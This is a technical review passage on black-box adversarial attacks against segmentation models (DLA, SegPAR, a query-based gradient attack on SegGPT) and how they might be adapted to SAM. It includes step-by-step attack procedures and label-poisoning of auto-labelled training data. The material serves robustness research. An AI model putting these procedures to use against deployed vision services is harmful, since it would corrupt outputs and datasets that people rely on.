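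Object detectors were harder to attack. At a perturbation limit of 10/255, the attack, using two surrogates and five queries, put the chosen false label on an object in 47% to 57% of images for four victim models, but in only 29% for DETR. DETR was the only victim built around a transformer, and it remained the hardest to attack at limits of 20/255 and 30/255. Enlarging the ensemble to five surrogates raised the success rate on DETR to 53%.

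The supplement to *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) also compares EBAD with two attacks that use queries alone. The aim was to make the detector ATSS miss every object, reducing its average precision, a measure of accuracy, from 0.54 to 0. EBAD did this with 10 queries. The other attacks used 1,837 and 3,500 queries and reduced average precision to 0.04 and 0.20, respectively. However, each EBAD query takes more computation. With five surrogates and a street photograph, a query took 5.5 seconds on a single graphics card, so 20 queries would take nearly two minutes.

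These results date from 2023, and EBAD no longer leads. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a transfer attack that lowered mIoU by 8.55 percentage points more than EBAD on average, at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Some of that lead may come from larger perturbations within the limit, since their MSE was about five times that of EBAD's. The paper also names only one surrogate for each test, so the comparison may not show what EBAD can do with a full ensemble.

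### The result on SAM

Jankowski and colleagues used EBAD for the same task as SimBA, inverting SAM's mask of a person. The columns on the right show the perturbation size on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Text prompt | IoU to original mask | MSE | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 96% | 29,549 | 172 | 247.6 |
| "human" | 94% | 27,322 | 165 | 243.2 |
| "man" | 93% | 28,199 | 168 | 244.3 |

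The masks hardly changed, whereas the modified FGSM had almost eliminated them. Even the 4% to 7% difference may not have been caused by the attack. Random noise, or resizing the image for the surrogates and then back, could shift the edge of a mask by that much, and the paper includes no control for either effect with EBAD.

The perturbation sizes are very hard to believe. A change of 172 levels is impossible for a mid-grey value, which can change by at most 128 before it reaches black or white. Two images of random noise differ by an MSE of about 11,000, and the attacked photographs would differ from the originals by nearly three times that. It would be remarkable if SAM still outlined the person almost perfectly after such a change.

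The figures also don't fit the method. EBAD's inner loop clips every change to the perturbation limit, so at the original limit of 8/255 the MSE cannot exceed 8², or 64. The reported MSE is about 460 times that. When Song and colleagues ran EBAD at 8/255, they measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 38 decibels, which corresponds to an MSE of 10 or 11 and a typical change of just over 3 levels.

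The SAM paper's text also seems inconsistent with its table. The paper reports that SimBA outperformed EBAD "despite the higher visibility of perturbations", which most naturally means that SimBA's changes were easier to see. But in the table, SimBA's typical change was 54 levels, less than a third of EBAD's. The phrase could conceivably refer to EBAD's perturbations, which would fit the table, but the sizes would still be implausible.

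A common programming error would produce numbers much like these. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and if a program subtracts two of them without converting them first, a negative result wraps around, so 100 − 103 gives 253. If a faint perturbation lowers about half the values by a few levels, half the recorded differences will be near 253 and the MSE will be around 32,000. This would also explain why the MSE varied so little between photographs, with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean, compared with 58% for SimBA.

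This explanation is a guess and doesn't fit the figures perfectly. Wrapping should make the largest change very close to 255, but the reported averages are a little lower. The error would also have to affect only EBAD, because the figures for the modified FGSM are consistent with each other.

The explanation matters because it determines what SAM withstood. If the perturbations were faint, the experiment is an ordinary case of poor transfer. If they were as large as reported, the program was not running EBAD as designed, and its failure is little evidence about the method. An image-handling fault could also have kept the intended perturbation from reaching SAM. Jankowski and colleagues do not state the perturbation limit, the number of queries or the victim loss for EBAD, so the paper does not establish which explanation is correct. The IoU figures may well be correct for the images tested,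 but they are weak evidence that SAM resists ensemble attacks and do not support ranking EBAD below SimBA.

### Size or similarity?

Jankowski and colleagues hypothesize that EBAD failed because it implicitly assumes surrogates similar to the victim, whereas they used the models from the original experiments, which are much smaller than SAM. ResNet101, for example, has 44.5 million parameters, while SAM has 636 million. This explanation combines two possible causes, the surrogates' smaller size and their many other differences from SAM.

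There is good evidence that similarity between the surrogates and the target matters. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* reports that on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, six surrogates built on ResNet50 reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet built on ResNet101 to 18.1%. When the same six surrogates were rebuilt on ResNet101, the mIoU fell to 4.0%. ResNet101 is also larger than ResNet50, so this test alone cannot show whether similarity or size made the attack stronger.

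Results on other victim models in the supplement suggest that size matters less. In the targeted test, the attack with five surrogates and 20 queries relabelled only 30% of the region's pixels on a PSPNet built on MobileNetV2, a compact network made for phones, but 60% on a PSPNet built on the much larger ResNeSt-101. On FCN, it relabelled 53% with MobileNetV2 and 35% with ResNeSt-101. All four figures are below the 69% to 93% of the main experiment, so an unfamiliar network weakened the attack whether it was small or large.

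Work on SAM itself suggests the same. Shen and colleagues had already transferred a damaging perturbation from the smallest SAM to the largest. In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (2024), a different attack on the largest SAM left its masks with a mean IoU of 69.0% against the reference masks, whether the surrogate had 91 million parameters or 308 million. The same attack failed to transfer to SEEM, a promptable segmentation model trained on different data with category labels, and the paper suggests this difference in training was the main reason.

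*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adding surrogates makes perturbations transfer better, with success rates above 90% even on proprietary models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but it is presumably far larger than the surrogates. A large victim can therefore be vulnerable to an ensemble of smaller models, at least when the task is to recognise what is in a picture.

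The difference in task between SAM and EBAD's original surrogates could matter more than the difference in size. Those surrogates label each pixel, so an attack on them can succeed by changing "road" to "building" without moving the road's edge. SAM's masks carry no labels, so a perturbation could make the surrogates completely mislabel an object and still leave SAM's outline of it intact. The original surrogates also take no prompt, and Jankowski and colleagues do not explain how they turned the goal of inverting one person's mask into a target for these models.

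An experiment could separate these causes, but it would first have to repeat the original run at 8/255 with 20 queries, check the magnitude of the perturbation in the images SAM receives, and compare the result with random noise of the same magnitude. After that, the simplest way to test the model-size explanation is to keep the surrogates and attack the smallest SAM. This cuts the difference in model size from about fourteen times to two, while the victim's task and training data stay the same. If model size was the obstacle, the attack should degrade its masks much more than those of the largest SAM.

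A second test would keep the largest SAM as the victim and compare two ensembles, one of small models that do SAM's job, such as MobileSAM and EfficientSAM, and one of semantic segmentation models with several hundred million parameters. The large models should be better surrogates if the size explanation is right, and the small ones should be better if the similarity explanation is right. Running each ensemble with and without the 20 queries would show whether tuning the ensemble weights helps against SAM once the surrogates produce perturbations that affect it.

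## Searching with line patterns and single pixels: query attacks on semantic segmentation

Researchers have built query attacks on segmentation that are much stronger than SimBA, but they tested them on semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel with a class, not on SAM. The results are still relevant to SAM because they show how much an attack's success depends on the method. After 50 queries on one street-scene model, SimBA reduced mIoU to 46%, while an attack that draws faint lines across the image reduced it to 2%.

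Query attacks on semantic segmentation came late. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) built a strong set of white-box attacks on segmentation models but left a black-box attack to future work, calling it a research question of its own. An attack on a segmentation model has to change the predicted labels of 100,000 or more pixels at the same time, rather than the single label a classifier assigns to an image.

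### Square Attack and its stripes

*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a score-based attack on classifiers and a common baseline for newer work. It begins by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and, in each stripe, raising or lowering each of the three colours at random by the full perturbation limit. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation of each colour inside it to the full limit, up or down at random, and queries the victim model. It keeps the square if the loss falls. The first squares cover 5% of the image, which on SAM's input would make them about 229 pixels wide, and they shrink as the search goes on.

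Unlike SimBA, Square Attack uses the full perturbation limit from the first query, and later squares can overwrite earlier ones. At a limit of about 13/255, it fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph that the model had classified correctly, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels independently, the average rose to 401. They argue that squares work well because a convolutional network processes an image through small square windows, and a square fills more of those windows than any other shape of the same area. SAM's encoder is a transformer, so this argument applies to it less directly.

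Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median on ResNet-50 from 11 queries to 26. On another classifier, VGG-16-BN, the median with stripes was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

### Why pixel labels make the search harder

*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, by Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues at Fudan University, identifies three difficulties in adapting query attacks on classifiers to semantic segmentation.

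Many decision-based attacks on classifiers start with an image distorted enough to be misclassified, then reduce the distortion while keeping the label wrong. This fails on segmentation because each pixel has its own label, and pixels return to their correct classes a few at a time as the distortion shrinks. Chen and colleagues therefore start from the clean image, stay within the perturbation limit throughout, and keep a change only if it lowers mIoU. They also tried judging changes by the share of correctly labelled pixels, but mIoU worked better.

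Successive changes also interfere with each other. One change might turn a pixel at the kerb from "road" to "pavement", and the next might turn it back. Chen and colleagues compared several shapes of change to see which interfered least. Noise over the whole image and overlapping square patches both left most outlines intact. Patches that did not overlap destroyed many outlines but showed up as coloured blocks. Thin lines did more damage than any of these and were harder to see. A line can also affect pixels it does not touch, since segmentation networks use context from the rest of the image.

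The last difficulty is the size of the search space. A full-size Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million colour values, and an attack could change each by any amount within the limit. Chen and colleagues allowed only the two extremes, so at a limit of 8/255 every change is either +8 or −8. With an otherwise random search on PSPNet, this restriction lowered mIoU after 50 queries from 48.8% to 33.6%. It helped less on ADE20K, a more varied collection with 150 classes, where mIoU fell from 26.6% to 23.5%.

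### The Discrete Linear Attack

Chen and colleagues combined these choices in the Discrete Linear Attack (DLA). Its perturbation has one sign per row or per column of the image, so on a full-size Cityscapes photograph the attacker searches over 1,024 or 2,048 signs instead of millions of colour values.

1. Spend the first fifth of the query budget on random line patterns, alternating between horizontal and vertical. Each line raises or lowers all its pixels by the full limit. Keep the pattern that gives the lowest mIoU.
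2. Flip every sign in that pattern and query again. Keep the flip only if mIoU falls.
3. Divide the lines into two blocks and try flipping each block separately, again keeping only flips that lower mIoU.
4. Halve the blocks and repeat until the budget runs out. If the blocks shrink to single lines first, start again with the whole pattern.

With 50 queries, the attacker tries ten line patterns and 40 flips. The flips cover the whole image, then its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and finally nine of the 32 blocks at the next level.

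The experiments used 150 images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table shows mIoU after 50 queries. SegFormer is built on a transformer and PSPNet on a convolutional network. Bandits estimates gradients from queries, and SignHunter flips the signs of the perturbation in ever smaller parts of the image.

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes | PSPNet, ADE20K | SegFormer, ADE20K |
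|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.83% | 80.43% | 37.68% | 43.74% |
| Random noise | 48.81% | 58.59% | 27.72% | 38.02% |
| Square Attack | 48.47% | 56.71% | 26.87% | 35.43% |
| SimBA | 46.27% | 54.17% | 26.36% | 36.70% |
| SignHunter | 33.52% | 41.38% | 24.21% | 32.56% |
| Bandits | 20.81% | 39.43% | 25.02% | 36.32% |
| DLA | 2.14% | 18.12% | 10.19% | 28.91% |

DLA also brought three other models below 4% on Cityscapes, including MaskFormer, which has a transformer decoder but a convolutional backbone. Chen and colleagues attribute SegFormer's better performance to self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers pass information between patches. SegFormer kept about two thirds of its original score on ADE20K, which they suggest is harder to attack because its images are more varied.

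DLA achieved most of its effect within ten queries, far fewer than the thousands that *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* describes. On Cityscapes, it reduced SegFormer's mIoU to 18.89% after ten queries, 18.12% after 50 and 17.78% after 200.

This suggests that the lines cause most of the damage and the search adds little. Tests of individual design choices support this. After 50 queries on SegFormer, mIoU was 17.5% when the attack started from vertical lines, 26.4% from horizontal lines, and 55.5% from random noise. Once the attack had a good line pattern, flipping signs block by block improved on random updates by only 0.76 percentage points at 200 queries. DLA may therefore have found a kind of pattern that these models handle badly, much as some models handle fog or snow badly. In that case, the victim model's outputs only help the attack choose a slightly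 more damaging version of the pattern.

### Two oddities in the comparison

Square Attack did surprisingly poorly in this comparison, hardly beating random noise, even though the published method starts with full-strength vertical stripes, which is almost what DLA does. Square Attack chooses a separate direction for each colour, which makes its stripes coloured, while DLA's formula gives each line a single sign. If that explains the gap, grey stripes must be vastly more damaging than coloured ones. The comparison may instead have left the stripes out, since Chen and colleagues give the starting size of the squares but do not mention stripes. Until someone checks this, the 48.47% is weak evidence against Square Attack.

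The clean scores may not be comparable with the scores under attack either. The random-noise baseline changes each colour value by at most half a level per query. After ten queries the typical change is under one level out of 255, yet SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes apparently fell from 80.43% to 59.22%. The next forty queries lowered it by only another 0.6 points. Noise that faint should have almost no effect, and any effect should keep growing after ten queries.

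A difference in how the scores were averaged could produce this pattern. As Croce and colleagues explain, researchers usually compute mIoU from the pixels of all test images together, and averaging over separate images gives a different number. If the clean score was computed one way and the attacked scores the other, part of every drop in the table would be an artefact of the averaging. This is a guess, and the ranking would stay the same even if it is right. The fall to 2.14% on PSPNet is very large even when measured from the 48.81% under random noise.

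White-box attacks still reduce mIoU further with much smaller changes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that 40 steps of PGD at 2/255 reduced a SegFormer model's mIoU to 3.8% on ADE20K. DLA left 28.91% at 8/255, although the two experiments may have used different versions of SegFormer. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports a white-box result of 0.1% for PSPNet on Pascal VOC at 1/255.

### SegPAR: changing a few pixels, class by class

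*SegPAR*, published in August 2026 by a group at Korea Aerospace University, lets the attacker change only about 5% of the pixels, but by any amount. The attack sets each of a chosen pixel's red, green and blue values to 0 or 255, so the pixel becomes black, white or one of six pure colours.

The hard part is choosing which pixels to change. SegPAR does this with reinforcement learning, in which a small network, the agent, proposes changes and receives a reward for good ones. In an earlier method, RFPAR, the agent works on the whole image. On segmentation, such an agent tends to find one large or easily fooled region and use its queries there. SegPAR instead divides the image by class, using the victim model's segmentation of the clean image. For each class, the agent receives only a crop around the class's region, chooses pixels inside that region, and earns a reward for label changes there.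 The attack therefore searches small classes, such as traffic signs, separately. When the reward stops improving, the attack keeps the best changes so far, resets the agent and starts a new round.

The reward addresses the interference that Chen and colleagues described. RFPAR's reward, adapted to segmentation, counts every pixel whose label differs from its label in the previous round. Suppose a road pixel becomes "pavement" in one round and "road" again in the next. The agent earns a point both times, although the second change undid the first. SegPAR compares each answer with the victim's original prediction. If $y^{(0)}$ is the original label of a pixel, $y$ its label before the new change and $\hat y$ its label afterwards, the pixel contributes

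$$r=\mathbf{1}[\hat y\neq y^{(0)}]-\mathbf{1}[y\neq y^{(0)}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The change from "road" to "pavement" now earns +1 and the change back costs 1. A pixel that moves from "pavement" to "building" earns nothing, because it was already wrong.

The group tested SegPAR on 100 images from each dataset with a limit of 1,000 queries. The mIoU here compares the victim's output with the correct labels.

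| Victim and dataset | Clean mIoU | After RFPAR | After SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 79.3% | 15.3% | 5.7% | 3.53% |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 80.2% | 56.6% | 34.1% | 3.96% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 78.0% | 52.7% | 48.1% | 3.89% |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 38.0% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 3.11% |
| SETR, ADE20K | 39.7% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 3.50% |

SETR, a transformer model, kept more than 60% of its score on both datasets. SegPAR's lead over RFPAR was small on SETR but much larger on PSPNet and SegFormer. When both methods used the older reward on DeepLabV3, dividing the picture by class made the attack faster. The scores for traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and riders dropped sharply within about 200 queries.

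On Pascal VOC, the new reward improved RFPAR's attack on DeepLabV3, lowering the remaining mIoU from 46.6% to 27.7%. On the larger Cityscapes images, it made RFPAR slightly worse, raising the remaining mIoU from 17.6% to 21.0%. The group suggests that in a large image the agent rarely finds a change that adds newly wrong pixels, so it gets too little reward to learn from. Searching one class at a time makes such changes easier to find.

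On a full-size Cityscapes photograph, 3.53% of the pixels is about 74,000, and SegPAR sets all of them to extreme colours. If the values they replace are mid-grey, the mean squared error is about 580, whereas DLA's cannot exceed 64. A 1,000-query SegPAR attack and a 50-query DLA attack therefore use different definitions of a small change, so their scores do not show which search is better.

### SegPAR against attackers with the weights

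The Korean group also compared SegPAR with white-box attacks that change few pixels. SegPAR often did better than PGD₀ and came close to the newer sPGD. This seems remarkable at first, since the white-box attacks could compute gradients.

The comparison favours SegPAR in two ways. Each white-box attack split its 1,000 gradient steps between five runs, one for each number of pixels, which left 200 steps per run, while SegPAR could use all 1,000 queries in one run. The white-box attacks also used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which Croce and colleagues had shown to be a poor choice for segmentation. Its gradient is largest for pixels that are already wrong, so the attack concentrates on those rather than on the ones that are still right. SegPAR's reward avoids a similar waste of effort. In the *TsallisPGD* comparison on PSPNet, PGD with cross-entropy left an mIoU of 7.3%,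 while the best attacks left 0.1%. The SegPAR paper calls for stronger white-box attacks designed for segmentation.

Query attacks can make adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images to become more robust, look safer than they are. SegPAR left a PSPNet trained with one such method, DDC-AT, at 38.2% on Pascal VOC. Croce and colleagues reduced a PSPNet trained with the same method to 0.1% at a limit of only 2/255. The two attacks use different kinds of perturbation, but the 38.2% is still not evidence that the model resists attack. *SegPGD* (2022) also brought an adversarially trained PSPNet close to zero on Cityscapes with 100 white-box steps.

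Black-box attacks are sometimes a stricter test than white-box attacks, because some defences make gradients uninformative without making the model safer. On one defended model for handwritten digits, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while *Square Attack* reduced it to 2.4% in a single run.

### Which attacks need the correct labels?

Square Attack's loss uses the true class and the victim model's score for every class. An attacker usually has an image without an expert annotation, but can use the victim's top prediction as the true class, because the attack targets only images that the classifier gets right.

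Chen and colleagues define DLA's goal in terms of the correct labels and do not mention using the first answer instead. An attacker could make the substitution by measuring mIoU between the outputs before and after each change. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) used that measure to evaluate attacks. On Cityscapes, the models are accurate enough that the substitution would probably change little. On ADE20K, where clean mIoU is around 40%, the first answer matches the correct labels much less closely, and the attack might look weaker when scored against those labels. SegPAR needs no annotation during the attack, since both its regions and its reward come from the first answer.

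### Adapting the attacks to SAM

Any attack designed to produce wrong labels needs a new goal on SAM. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), whose attacks plant a hidden trigger during training, changed the goal to producing distorted, erased or invented masks.

Adapting DLA to SAM would require only a new signal to guide the search. An attacker who wants to hide an object can replace mIoU with the IoU between the new mask and SAM's original mask, which requires neither classes nor correct labels. This signal would be less informative, though. On a street scene, flipping a block of lines can alter any of a dozen classes, and mIoU reflects changes in all of them. If the only prompt is one click on a small dog, most blocks do not touch the dog, and flipping them may have no visible effect on its mask. Clicking on several objects in each changed image would give the attacker more information.

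The attacker would also have to draw the lines at SAM's input size. If the service shrinks an uploaded picture by half, neighbouring lines of +8 and −8 average to zero. The same averaging would weaken SegPAR's isolated pixels.

SegPAR depends more heavily on classes because it uses them to divide the image. The simplest replacement is to treat the object and its background as two classes. If the aim is to hide the object, the attack would reward only the pixels that leave the mask. To damage many objects at once, an attacker could prompt SAM with a grid of points on the clean image and use the resulting masks as regions. Those masks can overlap, as with a shirt and the person wearing it, so the attacker would have to decide whether to count a pixel that drops out of both masks once or twice.

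How SAM would fare is uncertain. The transformer models held up best against both DLA and SegPAR, and SETR, the most resistant to SegPAR, has an encoder of the same general type as SAM's. But a transformer did not protect the models in a test closer to SAM's task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, attacked models that find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. These models take no prompt, but like SAM they return an object mask without a class. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and correct masks (1 is a perfect match) at a limit of 8/255.

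| Attack | Queries per image | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.781 | 0.681 |
| SimBA | about 17,000 | 0.715 | 0.541 |
| Square Attack | 10,000 | 0.370 | 0.162 |
| Bandits | 10,000 | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| SignHunter | 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.088 |

SimBA used the most queries and barely damaged the vision transformer's masks, while three other query attacks ruined them. Li and colleagues think SimBA did badly because it searches through low-frequency patterns, and a camouflaged object is hard to single out that way when both it and its surroundings consist mainly of low frequencies. That explanation may not apply to the people in the Warsaw photographs. Still, anyone who had tried only SimBA on this vision transformer would have concluded that the model resists query attacks, as Jankowski and colleagues did about SAM.

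The query budgets in this test are 200 times DLA's 50. The images measured 384 by 384 pixels, about a seventh of the area of SAM's input, so SignHunter might need many more queries on SAM. DLA makes more sense to try first because it takes only 50 encoder runs per image. Testing a single random line pattern, chosen without any queries, would show how much of the damage comes from the stripes alone.

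## Estimating gradients from returned images: the 2026 attack on SegGPT and Painter

In SimBA, Square Attack and DLA, the attacker tries a change and keeps it if it helps. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists gradient estimation as the other common approach. The attacker uses queries to estimate the gradient's direction, then follows it as a white-box attacker would. This looked unpromising for segmentation because, in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, a standard estimator given 50 or 200 queries did hardly more damage than random noise.

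In November 2026, Hu and colleagues used gradient estimation, with 39,000 queries per image, to remove people from SegGPT's output. Like SAM, SegGPT segments whatever a prompt specifies. The attack relied only on the model's outputs.

### Prompting with a coloured example

*Images Speak in Images* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Painter, the predecessor of SegGPT. Painter is a vision transformer that treats segmentation as filling in a missing image. The user supplies an example photograph, a coloured image showing its segmentation, and a new photograph. Painter produces the coloured segmentation of the new photograph.

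For a dataset with 150 classes and a background, Painter's colours use six levels each of red, green and blue, spaced 42 apart. Software rounds each pixel's colour to these levels to recover its class. To separate individual objects, Painter colours each object according to the position of its centre in the picture.

SegGPT (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps this design, with 307 million parameters, but its training assigns random colours for each sample. A cat might be red in one sample and green in the next, so the model has to learn from the example what to colour and how.

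SAM's prompt is usually a click or a box on the image itself, and its masks have no colours. The closest equivalent in Meta's SAM family is *SAM 2* (2024), which segments a video frame partly by using earlier frames and the masks it predicted for them.

Coloured output helps an attacker because it shows changes too small to alter the predicted class. If the red value of a pixel on a person falls from 168 to 155, rounding still gives the same class, but the attacker can see the change. The attack therefore resembles a score-based attack more than a decision-based one, even though SegGPT and Painter return no confidences. SAM's per-pixel values would provide the same kind of gradual signal.

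### How to estimate a gradient from queries

Suppose the attacker controls a list of numbers $p$ that defines the perturbation, and can compute a loss $L(p)$ from the victim's output. The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to change one number at a time and measure how the loss changes, which takes two queries per number. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes a method that takes only two queries, however long the list is. It changes all the numbers at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction. Researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use values of the loss but no derivatives.

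Hu and colleagues repeat this for $K$ random directions and average the results:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L(p+\mu v_k)-L(p-\mu v_k)}{2\mu}\,v_k .$$

Each entry of the direction $v_k$ is randomly set to +1 or −1, and $\mu$ is the size of the test step. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $v_k$.

Take a loss with two numbers, $L(a,b)=(a-3)^2+2(b-1)^2$, and start at $a=b=0$, where the loss is 11. The true gradient there is (−6, −4), but the attacker doesn't know that. With $\mu=0.1$, two directions give:

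| Direction | Loss after the step | Loss after the opposite step | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10.03 | 12.03 | −10 | (−10, −10) |
| (1, −1) | 10.83 | 11.23 | −2 | (−2, 2) |

Neither row is close to the true gradient, and the second has the wrong sign for $b$, but their average, (−6, −4), equals it exactly. The attacker then moves in the opposite direction. Increasing $a$ by 0.12 and $b$ by 0.08 lowers the loss from 11 to 9.99.

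The estimate is exact here because two perpendicular directions are enough for two numbers. With thousands of numbers and a few dozen directions, most of the estimate is noise. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the squared error grows in proportion to the number of variables and shrinks in proportion to the number of directions averaged. Smaller test steps do not solve this. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) finds that the error depends on the number of variables in the same way even when the slope along each direction is known exactly. Very small steps can also make the estimate worse, because noise in the system may exceed the difference between the two losses.

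The practical remedy is to search over fewer numbers. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) estimated gradients for a small perturbation, then enlarged it to the size of the image with a trained network or by interpolation. Together with a random-direction estimator, this cut the average number of queries against image classifiers by at least 93% compared with an attack that changed one colour value at a time.

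Hu and colleagues define their perturbation on a 64 by 64 grid with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers, and interpolate it to SegGPT's input size of 448 by 448 pixels. A short step along a gradient estimated from 32 directions makes about $\sqrt{32/12{,}288}$, or 5%, of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient. With the same 32 directions, a full-size perturbation of 602,112 numbers would reduce this to 0.7%.

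### The attack step by step

The attacker can query the victim with any example but does not know which one the user will choose later. The perturbation therefore has to work for examples that the attacker did not use to build it.

1. Submit the clean image with any suitable example and keep the coloured output.
2. Build a stand-in prompt from the clean image and that output. From now on, the model sees the picture under attack next to its own first answer.
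3. Find the objects in the first output and extend their region by about 12 pixels. The perturbation may change only this region.
4. Draw 32 random directions and query the model on both sides of each, which takes 64 queries.
5. Average the results, update the grid, and use one more query to record the new loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 600 iterations and keep the version with the lowest loss.

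The attack makes 600 × 65 = 39,000 queries per image, not counting the first. At ten queries a second, that takes 65 minutes. Estimating a single gradient by changing the 12,288 numbers one at a time would take 24,576 queries.

Hu and colleagues call the stand-in a Self-Prompt Surrogate, although it involves no surrogate model. They use it to pursue two goals, the first of which is to fade objects into the background. For this goal, the loss is the mean squared difference between the output colours in the region and the background colour, and each test step shifts the grid by 8 levels out of 255, half the perturbation limit in most of the experiments.

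The second goal is to merge separate objects by giving them the same colour. Its loss pulls the region towards the average colour of the objects in the first output and penalises any remaining variation in colour.

### How well it worked

The main tests used 200 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, each with at least two people. Hu and colleagues evaluated every attacked image with ten examples they had not used in the attack. For the fading goal, they report foreground retention, the share of the original object pixels that the model still marks as foreground. A value of 1 means the attack removed nothing. Unlike IoU, this measure ignores pixels the attack adds outside the object.

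The next table compares the stand-in prompt with a randomly chosen example at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Both versions had the same query budget, and the random examples came from the same kind of photograph as the attacked images. ConText and ConTextV, related models that segment text, were tested on 50 images containing text.

| Victim and task | Retention, stand-in prompt | Retention, random prompt |
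|---|---|---|
| SegGPT, separate objects | 0.155 | 0.918 |
| SegGPT, classes | 0.364 | 0.792 |
| Painter, separate objects | 0.460 | 0.627 |
| Painter, classes | 0.293 | 0.404 |
| ConText, text | 0.522 | 0.784 |
| ConTextV, text | 0.613 | 0.833 |

The attack on SegGPT was nearly useless with a random prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits the content and colours of one example and fails with another. That fits the smaller gap on Painter, whose fixed colours should make it less dependent on the example. The stand-in may also help because it makes the attack harder, by showing the model the correct answer for almost the same picture. A perturbation that succeeds despite this could be expected to succeed with a less relevant example too.

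Three other attacks on SegGPT, tested at the same limit, all left retention at 0.987 or higher, so the damage did not come from noise alone. One applied random perturbations in the same region, one pushed the output away from the original in any direction, and one tried to match a complete target image. The Warsaw experiment with SimBA had no such control.

The last attack's failure is odd, though, because its target was the output that a successful fading attack had produced under the stand-in prompt. If the objects had faded in that output, matching it should be almost the same task as fading them. They may have faded only partly under the stand-in prompt, which contains the right answer, and more fully under other examples.

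Smaller budgets weakened the attack considerably. The figures below are for SegGPT at 16/255. The final mean for separate objects is 0.148 rather than 0.155 because this test used one fixed example to obtain the first output.

| Queries per image | Separate objects, mean | Separate objects, median | Classes, mean | Classes, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.651 | 0.824 | 0.623 | 0.721 |
| 13,000 | 0.508 | 0.591 | 0.497 | 0.554 |
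| 26,000 | 0.265 | 0.226 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| 39,000 | 0.148 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

At the full budget, the median of 0.002 means that the people disappeared almost entirely on at least half the images. The mean is higher because the attack failed on some others. Even the smallest budget is far above the 50 queries of DLA and the 1,000 of SegPAR, though those attacks had different goals and targeted different models. The method's minimum may also be lower than 39,000. AutoZOOM used one direction per step until it first succeeded, and Hu and colleagues do not report results with fewer than 32 directions.

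The merging attack also worked, but with more mixed results. At 16/255, SegGPT's output contained 67% as many separate objects as before, and 40% of object pairs had merged. On Painter, only 21% of pairs merged, but only 6% of the original masks still had a match with an IoU of at least 0.5, so the attack seems to have broken up Painter's masks more than it joined them.

Hu and colleagues also tested limits of 8/255 and 32/255. On SegGPT, the merging attack was already fairly effective at 8/255, and raising the limit beyond 16/255 made it almost no stronger.

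The paper does not compare its attack with a white-box one, so it does not show how much the attacker lost by not having the weights. Someone with SegGPT's weights could replace the 64 queries in each iteration with one backward pass and get the exact gradient. On SAM, Attack-SAM needed only ten such passes to remove nearly the whole mask at 8/255.

### Damage to a detector trained on the labels

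People use these models to label training data for other models. Autodistill's *SegGPT*, a software package, uses SegGPT to label a folder of images from a handful of labelled examples. Hu and colleagues labelled 120 images with this package and used them to train YOLO-seg, a fast model that detects and outlines objects.

With clean labels, the detector reached an mAP50 of 0.761 on 30 clean validation images. mAP50 measures detection accuracy from 0 to 1, counting a detection as correct if its IoU with the true object is at least 0.5. When fading attacks had corrupted 30% of the labelled images, the score fell to 0.281.

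A drop this large from 36 bad images is plausible, because a detector trained on images with missing labels learns to treat people as background. But the experiment is small, and the paper does not report the score of a detector trained on the other 84 images alone, which would show how much of the drop comes from false labels and how much from having fewer good ones. At the full query budget, corrupting 36 images would take 1.4 million queries.

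The same harm could arise with SAM, because Autodistill also offers a package that labels images with Grounded SAM, which combines GroundingDINO and SAM. *Segment Anything* reports that Meta's released SA-1B dataset contains only masks that SAM generated automatically.

### What would carry over to SAM

The estimator needs only a loss computed from the output, so it would work unchanged on SAM if the service returned per-pixel values. The attacker could then replace the distance to a background colour with Attack-SAM's loss. Paranjape and colleagues have shown that this kind of estimate can be useful on SAM by using opposite random steps to improve its medical masks.

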